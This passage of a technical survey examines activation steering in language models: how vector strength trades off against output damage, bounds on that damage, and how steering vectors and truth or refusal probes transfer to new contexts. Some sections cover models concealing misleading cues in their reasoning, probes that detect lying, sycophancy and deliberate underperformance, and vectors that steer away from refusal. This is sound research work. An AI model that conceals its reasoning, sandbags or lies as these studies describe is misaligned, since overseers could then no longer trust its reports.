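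In two cases, steering moved a model's activations much farther than changing the prompt did. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave models ten worked examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. They also used a shuffled version in which the translations no longer matched the words. The natural change is the difference between the final activations on the two versions. To restore the task on shuffled prompts, they added a vector averaged from the attention heads that mattered most for the task. This vector was 26 times as long as the median natural change in Llama and 77 times as long in Qwen, where the task was changing verbs to the past tense. It recovered 82% of the effect of copying in the correct activations at all the remaining layers in Llama, and 54% in Qwen.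 When they scaled the vector down to the natural size, it had almost no effect.

They chose settings where steering worked well, so these ratios may not be typical. But *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) also reports that a steering vector often has to be about as long as the activation, or longer.

Steering vectors can leave the natural region without causing collapse, as those of Shih and colleagues were far outside it and still produced the right answers. The path seems to matter as well as the distance. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), models answered questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering in a straight line passed far from the natural activations, while steering along a curve fitted to them gave outputs closer to the model's normal ones.

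### How rising strength leads to collapse

While the steering strength α is small, the intended effect grows in proportion to α, but general damage grows in proportion to α². For example, if the effect is α and the damage is 0.1α², the damage is a tenth of the effect at a strength of 1, half of it at 5 and equal to it at 10.

The square appears whenever damage means distance from the unsteered output. A common measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is at its minimum when α is zero, so it has no first-order term. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, write it as

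KL ≈ ½ α² vᵀGv

where G describes how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to each direction. G depends on the activation, so the same vector at the same strength can be cheap in one context and costly in another. Using G to choose a direction reduced unwanted changes, by a median factor of 1.4 on GPT-2 Small and 2.2 on Llama-3-8B compared with difference of means. The only behaviors in these tests were verb endings, such as changing "run" to "runs".

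Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive the whole strength–effect curve for a simplified model. They make strong assumptions:

- Each concept is a separate set of tokens, such as lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters.
- Each context contains tokens from only one concept.
- The model turns a context's activation into token scores in a single linear step.
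- Training has reproduced the probabilities in the data perfectly.

They then steer toward one concept with a difference-of-means vector. As the steering strength increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths, so over some range of strengths the target concept gains probability while the output is still varied. The peaks occur at different strengths in different contexts. The total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve, a tanh function with a rescaled strength axis. At extreme strengths, all the probability goes to the few tokens most strongly associated with the target.

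The model's error in predicting ordinary text also grows with α² at first. In each context, the coefficient is half the variance in how strongly the likely next tokens are associated with the target concept, so steering increases the error more where these associations vary more. The first-order term is zero only because the model already fits its data perfectly. On a task where the model does badly, such as TruthfulQA, a small amount of steering can help.

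Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 models with up to 8 billion parameters and 12 concepts. Individual tokens showed the predicted peaks, and prediction error was U-shaped around zero in every model. The S-shaped curve appeared in most cases, but it was less clear for lying than for simpler concepts such as joy, so it may be unreliable for honesty vectors. Their measure was also lenient because it counted any word linked to the concept, even in nonsensical text.

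The curve flattens partly because probabilities cannot exceed 1. If the probability of refusing is p, a small increase in its log-odds raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase. That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. In a context where the model already refuses almost everything, steering it further toward refusal causes more damage but almost no more refusals.

S-shaped curves also make it misleading to compare contexts at only one strength. If two contexts have logistic curves with the same height and steepness but midpoints at strengths of 5 and 6, the effect in the second context is 40% of the effect in the first at a strength of 3, and 99% at a strength of 10. Pinto found that such ratios vary with strength in agents, and he recommends comparing midpoints. He notes that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive the curve for one context at a time and never compare two.

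Because of normalization, later layers receive less information about the prompt as steering strength increases. Each later layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it, so a larger steering vector leaves a smaller share for the original activation. If the original activation has length 10, and we add α times a vector v of length 1 at right angles to it, then rescaling the sum to length 1 reduces the original activation's component to 10/√(100 + α²). That is 0.71 at a strength of 10, 0.32 at 30 and 0.10 at 100.

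Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in transformers of the usual design, adding a steering vector at every position with increasing strength moves the output scores toward a limit that depends only on the vector. The limit is therefore the same in every target context, and contexts differ only in how much strength it takes to get close to it. At a strength of 200, the most likely next words under a "lying" vector included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth".

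Keeping activations at their original length is not always the safest way to steer. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested seven models and found that probes worked about as well on activations rescaled to a standard length, so the concepts lie in an activation's direction and hardly at all in its length. But when they turned activations strongly toward a concept, to a cosine of 0.7, letting the activations grow by 20% gave the lowest perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) in every test. Turning an activation toward a concept at fixed length also shrinks the component that carries everything else, to 0.71 of the total length at a cosine of 0.7 and 0.44 at a cosine of 0.9.

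*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar curves in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. As steering strength increased, preference for the target concept rose linearly, then levelled off. The ability to give any valid answer was highest near zero strength and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. The researchers attribute this fall to activations leaving the region they normally occupy. Their formula fits the curves well, but they assume that such a region exists and that validity declines outside it.

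Steering can do more damage in one direction than in the other. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B lost coherence earlier and more steeply when the vector amplified a personality trait than when it suppressed one. Suppression moves the model toward neutral replies, which it often gives anyway. Weak steering can do little damage in either direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which strengths of 1 and −1 lowered scores on exam questions by only a couple of percentage points.

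### A bound on how far the output can move

The most relevant published guarantee comes from work on shortening a model's written reasoning. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, built a vector from 50 pairs of wordy and concise solutions to math problems. It shortened the reasoning by up to 67% with no loss of accuracy. To choose the strength, they bound the change in the next-token probabilities. For a vector of length one,

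KL ≤ ¼ a²α² + ¼ aLα³ + (1/16) L²α⁴

Here a is the rate at which the output scores change as the activation starts to move along v, and L is an upper bound on how quickly the model's response to small changes can vary along the way. The proof has three steps.

1. The output scores move by αa, plus a curvature term of at most ½Lα².
2. The KL divergence is at most a quarter of the square of the total movement.
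3. Squaring αa + ½Lα² and dividing by four gives the bound.

If a and L are both 1, the bound is 0.0028 at a strength of 0.1 and 0.56 at a strength of 1, about 200 times as large. Azizi and colleagues set a limit of 0.001 and solve for the largest strength that satisfies it. On one model, that strength was close to the one at which accuracy began to fall.

In practice, the guarantee is weaker than the formula implies. The estimate of a is the median over 50 calibration activations, so half of those activations have a higher value. The estimate of L comes from the 95th percentile. Neither estimate uses data from a new context, although a developer could repeat both on unlabeled target prompts.

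The bound also covers only one activation and one next token. A KL divergence of 0.001 can change the probability of any event by at most 2.2 percentage points, but divergences add up as the model generates text. Even if the divergence stayed within 0.001 at each of 500 tokens, the total could reach 0.5, which allows a change of up to 50 percentage points in the probability of a behavior such as refusing.

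### What carries over from domain adaptation

The theory applies unchanged to probes, including a probe that decides when to switch steering on. Density ratios and support coverage still help find target activations that were rare or absent in the source, but they don't measure where adding the vector moves those activations.

Other parts need a new loss that combines the shortfall in the steered behavior with the damage to other behaviors, instead of counting wrong answers. With this loss, λ becomes the smallest combined source and target loss that any single vector can achieve. The weak modulus of transfer becomes the worst target loss among vectors that do well on the source, which is the problem with (1, 0) and (2, 1) above.

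Separate limits for benefit and damage may be more practical than one combined loss. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) treats a similar problem for classifiers, where one kind of error must stay below a limit. It uses a separate directed measure for each kind of error and examines how strict the source limit must be to guarantee the desired limit on the target.

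The impossibility results apply only to the parts of the loss that need labels, such as whether an answer is true or whether a refused request was really harmful. A developer who has the target prompts can measure the refusal rate without labels by running the steered model on them. Forecasting the refusal rate matters when the prompts are not yet available, when there are too many vectors to test, or when a trial run could itself do harm.

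A transfer bound for steering is possible in principle. The following one is also original to this reference. Let v have length one and α be positive. Let W(S, T) be the average distance between source and target activations after pairing them as cheaply as possible, as in the optimal transport method that Chen and Xia use. Let K be the fastest rate at which the gradient of m can change as the activation moves. Then

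|average effect in T − average effect in S| ≤ α K W(S, T)

The effect at an activation h is the change in m along the line from h to h + αv. Moving h by a distance w changes the gradient at each point of that line by at most Kw, and so changes the effect by at most αKw. Suppose the source effect is 1, α is 1 and K is 0.5. If W is 1, the target effect is between 0.5 and 1.5. If W is 3, the range is −0.5 to 2.5, so the bound allows the effect to reverse.

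W is hard to estimate and has the same value in both directions, like Chen and Xia's measure of covariate shift, so any asymmetry has to come from the vectors' effects in their source contexts. K must hold at every point between the original and steered activations, including regions where no prompt provides data. The function m must also be the same in both contexts. If h includes only the steered token's activation, the rest of the prompt can change m through attention, and such a change is steering's counterpart to concept shift.

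As of late 2026, there appears to be no published bound on a steering vector's effect or damage in a target context based on its performance in its source context.

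## Experiments that move a vector to new prompts, cues and datasets

The direct way to test how well a steering vector transfers is to build it in one context, use it in another and compare the results. In these experiments, most vectors that work in their source context keep at least part of their effect elsewhere. The results conflict on whether the source or the target determines how much of the effect remains.

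### Adding an instruction to the prompt

Tan and colleagues ran an early large test in 2024 on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them written by a language model to probe traits such as narcissism, power-seeking or religious belief. They also included TruthfulQA, with a vector that contrasts true and false answers.

Each shift kept the same questions but added a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the trait. For the belief that no human is watching, one such sentence was "You believe you are not being watched by humans." In two of the four shifts, the vector came from ordinary prompts, and the target prompts had the sentence in the user's message. In the other two, the vector came from prompts whose system message pushed one way, and the target prompts had a user message that pushed the other way.

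They measured transfer from context A to context B by relative steerability:

relative steerability = (steerability in B of the vector from A) / (steerability in B of the vector from B)

If the vector from A has a slope of 1.2 in B and the vector built in B has a slope of 2.0, relative steerability is 0.6. A value of 1 means the transferred vector works as well as one built for the target. Zero means it has no effect, and a negative value means it works in the opposite direction to the target's own vector. All vectors for a behavior had the same length, so that a vector would not score higher just because it was longer.

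Behaviors that were easy to steer on ordinary prompts were usually easy to steer on altered ones. The rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Steerability was lower on average on the altered prompts, particularly for Qwen. The two models also agreed on which behaviors were easy to steer, with a rank correlation of 0.769 on ordinary prompts and 0.586 on altered ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But each dataset supplied both the vector and the test questions, so a high score could come from a good vector or from questions that were easy to influence.

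They also tested whether a difference in the unsteered model's behavior between source and target could warn of poor transfer. Vectors transferred somewhat worse when this difference was larger, with correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. If these are rank correlations like the others, the difference accounts for about 7% and 21% of the variation in ranks. The analysis left out cases with a steerability below 0.25, where the ratio would be mostly noise, so it provides little evidence about targets that are hard to steer at all. The pattern is inconvenient because people usually want to steer a model toward something it does not already do.

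In some datasets, steering moved almost half of the inputs in the wrong direction. These reversals occurred in the source context, so the shift did not cause them. The answer format partly explained them. Tan and colleagues had shuffled the answer letters, but the vectors still worked better when the target answer was a particular letter, which varied between datasets. Reversals in a target context are therefore evidence of failed transfer only if they are more frequent there than in the source.

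### New cues and question sets

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, published in July 2026, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues used questions containing a cue that pointed to a wrong answer and checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the cue. The four cues were the opinion of a Stanford professor, a block of metadata, a hint about gaming the grader and an unethical insider tip. The questions came from MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science) and BBH (a mix of difficult reasoning tasks).

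Their main vectors were differences of means between reasoning that mentioned the cue and reasoning that did not. They measured a vector's effect as the share of answers that gained a mention of the cue minus the share that lost one. If 22% gained one and 16% lost one, the effect is 6 percentage points.

Of three models, only the largest, Gemma-3 12B, responded reliably to the vector. With the professor cue, its mentions of the cue rose by 26 points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA. Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3.5 9B changed little in most settings. On MMLU, Gemma-3 12B followed the cue about as often with the vector as without it, but the share of those answers that concealed the cue fell from 31% to 5%.

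The researchers then used each vector in the other settings, moving between cues on GPQA and between question sets with the professor cue. They compared the transferred vector's effect in the target setting with the effect of the target's own vector there, and with the transferred vector's effect in its source setting.

| Correlation of the transferred effect with | Between cues | Between question sets |
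|---|---|---|
| Effect of the target's own vector | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| The same, measured on separate halves of the questions | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Effect of the transferred vector in its source | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The top row is inflated because both effects use the same questions and the same unsteered answers. If the unsteered model happens to mention the cue less often than usual, every vector appears to work better. To remove this shared error, Nguyen and colleagues randomly split each target's questions in half, tested the target's own vector on one half and the transferred vectors on the other, and repeated this 500 times. The correlations fell to 0.41 and 0.75. But halving the samples adds noise, which also lowers correlations. After they corrected for this noise, both results were consistent with a perfect correlation, though the correction was imprecise for cues.

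The evidence that the target matters more is therefore stronger for question sets than for cues, but still limited. Only one of the nine combinations of model and question set showed a large effect, so the correlation depends heavily on transfers into that one. The researchers also chose a different steering layer for each setting, from layer 3 to layer 41 in the largest model, so they cannot separate the effect of the layer from that of the questions.

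The method used to build the vector made little difference. Four methods raised mentions on MMLU by 24 to 28 points in the largest model, including one that trained the vector on a sentence about considering hints in general. On GPQA, the trained vectors were almost at right angles to the difference-of-means vectors but had similar effects. If many different vectors produce the same effect in a given target, a vector's source will appear unimportant.

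### New wordings of the same task

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result for function vectors, which make a model perform a task, such as giving a word's antonym, rather than display a trait. To build one, a researcher records the model's activations when it sees several worked examples followed by a new word, then subtracts its activations for the same word without the examples. Adding the difference to the model's activations on a prompt without examples makes it act as if it had seen them.

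Nadaf tested 12 tasks, including antonyms, capital cities, plurals and spelling words backwards, on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each task had eight wordings, such as "The opposite of hot is" and "antonym(hot) =". Nadaf built a vector from each wording and applied it to the other seven, giving 56 transfers per task for each model and 4,032 in total.

Changing the wording usually lowered accuracy only slightly, if at all. On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, antonym vectors were 73.8% accurate with their own wording and 74.4% accurate with other wordings. The largest drop was in translation from English to Spanish, from 83.3% to 65.6%. Accuracy on the source wording correlated with accuracy on the target wording at 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the model. Antonym vectors from the eight wordings ranged from 10% to 92% accuracy on their own prompts. Nadaf concludes that most apparent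 transfer failures come from weak source vectors.

### Why the two studies disagree

One explanation is that Nadaf's tasks differ in difficulty. Every transfer stays within one task, so source and target accuracy are both high on easy tasks and both low on hard ones. Nadaf finds that the task alone explains 40% to 58% of the variation in transfer accuracy, which would produce correlations of about 0.63 to 0.76 even if all wordings gave equally good vectors. The reported correlations are higher, equivalent to 64% to 86% of the variation, so the source wording also seems to matter, although the two analyses may not cover exactly the same transfers.

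The scores also differ, because Nadaf measures accuracy after steering, while Nguyen and colleagues subtract the unsteered result. Nadaf's scores therefore include what the model can do without a vector. The base Llama model formed past tenses correctly 50% of the time without steering and never spelled a word backwards correctly. Such differences between tasks would create a correlation between source and target even if the vectors did nothing. Subtracting the unsteered result removes this effect, so correlating the gains in accuracy in Nadaf's data would show how much of the relationship is due to the vectors.

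Relative steerability can completely hide the target's influence. Suppose one target's own vector has a slope of 2, another's has a slope of 0.5, and a transferred vector achieves 90% of that slope in each target. The transferred slopes are 1.8 and 0.45, so the target appears to determine the effect. But relative steerability is 0.9 for both targets, so they show no difference on that measure.

A third possibility is that Nadaf selected vectors that worked. The main transfer results exclude tasks with an average source accuracy of 10% or less, and each accuracy is the best over all layers and strengths tried. Reporting the best accuracy makes transfer look safer than it would be at a strength chosen in advance. Excluding the weakest sources probably does not explain the high correlation with source quality, since a narrower range of source quality would normally lower the correlation. Nguyen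 and colleagues kept many vectors that had almost no effect in their source. Differences between those source effects are mostly noise, which probably helps explain why source effects predicted so little.

The two experiments' results probably differ mainly because the experiments varied different things. In the first-order effect g_B·v_A, g_B comes from the target and v_A from the source, so whichever varies more across an experiment will tend to explain more of the differences in the effect. The targets varied widely in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, which moved vectors between question sets on which the same model's response ranged from 6 to 26 points. In Nadaf's experiment, the vectors varied more, because it moved vectors of very uneven quality between rewordings of a single task.

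Other work confirms that the source can matter a great deal when the target stays the same. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares several places to read the activations that go into a vector. Two methods that used the last token instead of an average over the answer raised steering success on held-out questions by 0.20 to 0.41. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examines whether the geometry of the source data predicts such differences.

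A developer therefore needs to check both the vector and the target. Testing the vector in its source context can reveal that it is weak, but not whether the target will respond to it. The average gradient on unlabeled target prompts can help predict that response.

### How often steering reversed

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested steering vectors outside the context they were built in, and the average behavior moved the wrong way in only 3 of 24 cases. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language technology and used them on political questions, and vice versa. Across four models, with steering toward and away from sycophancy, the average moved as intended in 14 of 16 cases. The effect was clear in 9 of these, meaning that the confidence interval excluded zero. Among the cases with a clear effect in the source domain, the median vector kept 46.5% of it in the new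 domain. Vectors for hallucination, the invention of false information, moved the average as intended in 7 of 8 cases on TruthfulQA.

Nadaf found that steering lowered a task's average accuracy below the unsteered level in at most 1% of cases. That figure is lower because it uses the best layer and strength, and Nadaf notes that steering could still have moved many individual inputs the wrong way.

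The results of Nguyen and colleagues show that an average can hide many changes in individual answers, even when the context stays the same. On GPQA, the average moved the wrong way in 4 of 12 combinations of model and cue, by no more than 7 points. But in every combination, between 8% and 16% of answers lost a mention of the cue. For the largest model with the grader cue, about 15% of answers gained a mention and 15% lost one, so the average hardly moved although almost a third of the answers changed. Not every loss is a meaningful reversal, since any small disturbance can change the course of a long piece of reasoning.

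Transfer can also make a vector's effect stronger than intended. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tests writing-style vectors on summaries and emails. In both models, a vector for tweet style had a larger effect than in its source context, while vectors for second-person narration and for text with headers became much less effective.

### How often the output broke down

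Most of these designs were unlikely to detect collapse. Tan and colleagues compared the scores of two possible answers at a single token, which cannot reveal incoherent text. Nadaf allowed at most ten tokens of output and reported the best strength. Nguyen and colleagues let the models write at length, and the share of looping or incoherent answers rose by 2 to 3 percentage points on average and by 8 in the worst GPQA setting. However, they used only moderate strengths and kept only questions the unsteered model had answered coherently.

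Raj found a more serious problem when he had the models write freely. He had chosen steering strengths that kept estimated losses on three ability tests within 3 percentage points. For each prompt, he collected an unsteered response and one response steered in each direction. In 12 of the 288 sets, at least one response had not finished after 4,096 tokens.

That is only 4% overall, but all 12 came from Llama 3.1, which answered 24 prompts for each behavior. Seven occurred when steering away from refusal and five when steering toward hallucination, so those two vectors failed on 29% and 21% of prompts. Raj removed these sets before scoring the responses, so the behavior scores do not reflect them. The ability tests did not detect the failures either, because they did not require long answers.

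### What multiple-choice scores hide

A refusal vector that had worked on multiple-choice questions did not increase refusal in Raj's open-ended test. An AI judge scored refusal from 0 to 4, and the average was 2.62 without steering, 2.25 when steering away from refusal and 2.51 when steering toward it. Steering in either direction raised hallucination from 1.86 to about 2.08. Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 when steering away from it and 2.77 when steering toward it.

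In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in published vectors for two Llama-2 chat models. The refusal vector greatly raised the score for the refusing option but did not increase refusal in written responses. The sycophancy vector failed on multiple-choice questions but increased sycophancy in written responses. Multiple-choice tests can therefore miss a vector's effect on written responses or indicate one that does not occur.

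Part of the reason is that a vector can encode the answer's letter instead of its meaning. Gao and colleagues built vectors from questions about social norms in which A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected. They then changed only which letter stood for which label. With the original letters, steering raised the intended label's score by 4.63 relative to the label it was contrasted with. In two of the five new arrangements, steering lowered that relative score, by 0.33 and 0.97, because the vector still pushed the model toward the original letter.

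But vectors mostly followed the meaning in one of the four models and on a second dataset of moral judgments. Shuffling the letters reduces the risk that a vector will follow the letter instead, but Tan and colleagues still found letter bias after shuffling.

Open-ended tests can also mislead. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) notes that strong steering often produces degenerate text, which an AI judge may mistake for the intended behavior, for example by scoring nonsense as hallucination.

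## Tests of whether tasks share one honesty direction or one refusal direction

If a model represented honesty along the same direction in every task, a vector built from trivia questions would also work on legal or medical ones. Researchers have mostly tested this idea with probes, because scoring a probe on a new task takes much less work than generating and judging steered text. Truth probes often fail on tasks unlike those they were trained on. Refusal probes transfer much better from some tasks to others than in reverse, yet refusal vectors from different sources tend to have similar effects when used for steering.

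### Truth probes on unfamiliar tasks

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model had just answered a question correctly. Their seven datasets covered factual questions, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. The main results come from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and results for Phi-4 Mini and Llama-3.1-8B were similar.

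The probes transferred well among sets of general factual questions but poorly to and from biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Pairs with higher similarity tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59, so similarity accounted for about 35% of the variation in transfer.

"Orthogonal" (at right angles) is too strong a word for these results. Qwen's activations have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in that space usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero. A similarity of 0.3 is therefore clear evidence that two probes have something in common, though perhaps too little for good transfer. Azizian and colleagues also fitted probes that used as few dimensions as possible, and most pairs shared less than 15% of those dimensions. But this kind of fitting tends to pick one dimension arbitrarily from a group that carries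 the same information, so it understates the overlap.

They then tested whether one task's direction could be built from the others. For each target task, they used labeled target data to find the best weighted sum of the other six tasks' probes. This combined probe still did worse than one trained on the target alone. A single probe trained on the other six tasks together also did much worse than the target's own probe. The target's best direction is therefore not a weighted sum of the six fitted probes, but the tasks could still share a direction that each fitted probe captures only in part.

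A probe trained on all seven tasks performed nearly as well as the task-specific probes, and so did the sum of the seven separate probes. Azizian and colleagues see this as further evidence that the directions are separate, since overlapping directions would interfere when added. A single probe can work on two tasks even when their directions are separate. Suppose true and false answers lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in task A, and at (0, 1) and (0, −1) in task B. The probe (1, 0) is perfect on A but useless on B, while (1, 1) is perfect on both, so λ in the Ben-David bound is zero. But because both probes are perfect on A, data from A gives no reason to choose (1, 1).

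### General and specific truth directions together

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and task-specific truth directions exist side by side. Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B, and their main data were true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical conduct. They also used lies from earlier tests of insider trading, role-play and deliberate underperformance, and built two harder sets:

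- In sycophantic lying, the model abandons its earlier answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.
- In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement defies the user's expectation and counts as the lie.

The probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen item of one class higher than a randomly chosen item of the other. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

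Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of statement worked well on the other four but scored only about 0.55 on the two harder sets. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, well below chance. This is an extreme case of concept shift, because true statements have the label "lie" in one set and "honest" in the other.

Ying and colleagues' probe trained on all the sets did about as well on each set as the best probe trained on any single set. Azizian and colleagues likewise found that a single probe can work on every task in its training data, but their six-task probes mostly failed on new tasks. Ying and colleagues warn that even broadly trained probes may miss new types of deception. Their better results between single tasks may also be partly due to their data, because most of the five kinds were short statements written by the same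 language model, while Azizian and colleagues' tasks ranged from trivia to multistep arithmetic.

To separate the general directions from the specific ones, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the sets, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this several times. The first direction was 85% accurate on logic, 100% accurate on insider trading, and in between on the other sets. After removing the directions shared by all or several sets, they trained new probes on single sets, which were still accurate on their own set but close to chance on the others. In a separate test, they erased information about one kind of truth and retrained the probes, which then transferred to some kinds of statement and failed on others. Some directions are therefore shared by a few tasks but not by all.

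Cosine similarity between probes predicted transfer better when corrected for how much the activations vary along each direction. In this model, most of the variation lies along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, and a probe's weights on the rest hardly affect its scores. The Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by weighting each direction in proportion to the variance of the target activations along it. Suppose the variance is 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and two probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, but the corrected value is 0.83. The corrected measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary one.

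That figure is less useful for forecasting than it seems, because the measure compares the source probe with a probe trained on the target, which requires target labels. The measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data. Since the target's own probe was nearly perfect, a source probe that agreed with it would also do well. The correction may also be wrong for steering. A probe can ignore a direction in which activations hardly vary, but a steering vector can still push activations along it.

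Further training can change how well a probe transfers from one task to another. In the base version of Llama-3-70B, before chat training, probes for factual statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat version they scored 0.62. Evidence of transfer in one version of a model may therefore not apply to a later one.

### Correct answers on exams and on TruthfulQA

Armstrong and colleagues also found low cosine similarities, but their results show that noise can produce a low value. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they built directions for correct answers from ARC (science exam questions), the biology part of MMLU, and TruthfulQA. No two directions had a similarity above about 0.31, and most pairs were below 0.17.

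In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the ARC and MMLU directions had a similarity below 0.16, but choosing answers with the ARC direction beat the baseline by 20.4 percentage points on MMLU biology, almost as much as the 24.3 points on ARC. The MMLU direction gave no improvement on MMLU biology. It was probably a poor estimate, because MMLU supplies only 10 to 30 examples per subject to build the direction from. Even two estimates of the same direction have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 if each contains random error twice as long as the direction.

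Other failures of the ARC direction are harder to attribute to noise. On TruthfulQA, it gained 4.8 to 12.9 points in the three smallest models, while directions built from TruthfulQA gained 38.1 to 44.9. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, it lowered accuracy by 11.0 to 26.7 points. It also failed to help when the format changed. When Armstrong and colleagues used it to choose among answers a model had written, accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% without it.

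Armstrong and colleagues conclude that activations contain more information about correctness than the model's output does. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the ARC direction separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the baseline, which was the probability the model assigned to each answer's wording. All the gains depend on this baseline, which may understate the information in the output because the prompt did not show the alternatives.

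Two papers from late 2026 used other baselines and found much smaller gains. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to an error detector that already used the model's output raised AUROC by 0.002 to 0.060. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe for correctness with predictions from features of the prompt, such as the question's category. The probe was at most 3 points more accurate, which is within the noise. A direction that seems to represent truth may therefore partly represent question difficulty, and adding it would not supply a fact the model lacks.

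The same paper gives a reason to expect refusal to be different. The model decides whether to refuse, so its activations must encode that decision, but whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and the model doesn't have to represent it.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety

Son and colleagues used 213 matched sets of four prompts to compare two reasons for refusing. In one set, the first prompt might ask for the phone number of a character in a novel, which the model cannot know, and the second for that of a private individual, which it should not give out. The two matching controls ask for the numbers of a national library and an apartment building's management office. The researchers used Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, along with a version of each that they had further trained to refuse for both reasons. They kept only sets in which all six models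 refused the first two prompts and answered the controls.

For each reason, they subtracted the average activation on the controls from the average on the refused prompts. The cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 given earlier comes from the layer where the two resulting directions were most alike. Probes gave a much less even picture:

| Prompts tested | Probe for the same kind of refusal | Probe for the other kind |
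|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusals and controls | 95–96% | 80–86% |
| Safety refusals and controls | 82–86% | 58–63% |

Son and colleagues propose that a mechanism shared by safety and knowledge refusals first triggers the refusal, and the model's last layers then specify the reason. On this account, a safety probe also works for knowledge refusals because safety refusals depend mostly on the shared mechanism. Knowledge refusals depend more on a part specific to them, and a probe that relies on that part fails on safety refusals.

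Son and colleagues split each of the two directions into a common part, along the line midway between them, and a remainder. The common part has a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the remainder 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths follow from the cosine similarity alone and are the same for both directions by construction, so they cannot explain why one probe transfers better than the other.

### Other explanations of the asymmetry

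Part of the gap arises because knowledge refusals are further from their controls, which makes them easier to detect even with a signal common to both kinds of refusal. Dividing the transferred probe's margin above 50% by the margin of the target's own probe is a simple way to adjust for this. A gap remains after the adjustment, with the safety probe keeping 66% to 80% of the margin on knowledge refusals and the knowledge probe keeping only 24% to 39% on safety refusals.

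A textbook model of classification gives a stricter check. Assume that activations scatter around their averages in a bell-shaped pattern, that the pattern is the same for all four groups, and that each probe is the best possible one with a well-placed threshold. Then

accuracy of a transferred probe = Φ(ρz)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and z is the point at which Φ equals the accuracy of the target's own probe. The number ρ measures how far the two signals overlap, and it is the same in both directions. For the original Llama-3-8B, the safety probe's 84.7% accuracy on knowledge refusals implies that ρ is 0.63. The knowledge probe should then be 72% accurate on safety refusals, but its actual accuracy was 59%. Common and specific parts are therefore not enough to explain the asymmetry unless the groups also differ in some way that the model leaves out.

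A misplaced threshold can lower a probe's accuracy even when its scores separate the two groups well. A probe scores each activation and predicts refusal if the score exceeds a threshold. Son and colleagues trained probes on one kind of refusal, tested them on the other without changing the threshold, and reported accuracy. Every knowledge refusal in their data involves something fictional, nonexistent or unverifiable, while the safety prompts and their controls involve real people and institutions. A knowledge probe that partly detects unfamiliar names would therefore give low scores to both the safety refusals and their controls. For example, if the refusals scored about −1 and the controls about −3, a threshold of 0 would label nearly all of them as answerable, for an accuracy near 50%, even though a threshold of −2 would separate them well.

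The spread of scores may also differ between the groups. The names in the safety prompts could vary in familiarity for reasons unrelated to refusal, which would add noise to a knowledge probe's scores that no threshold could remove.

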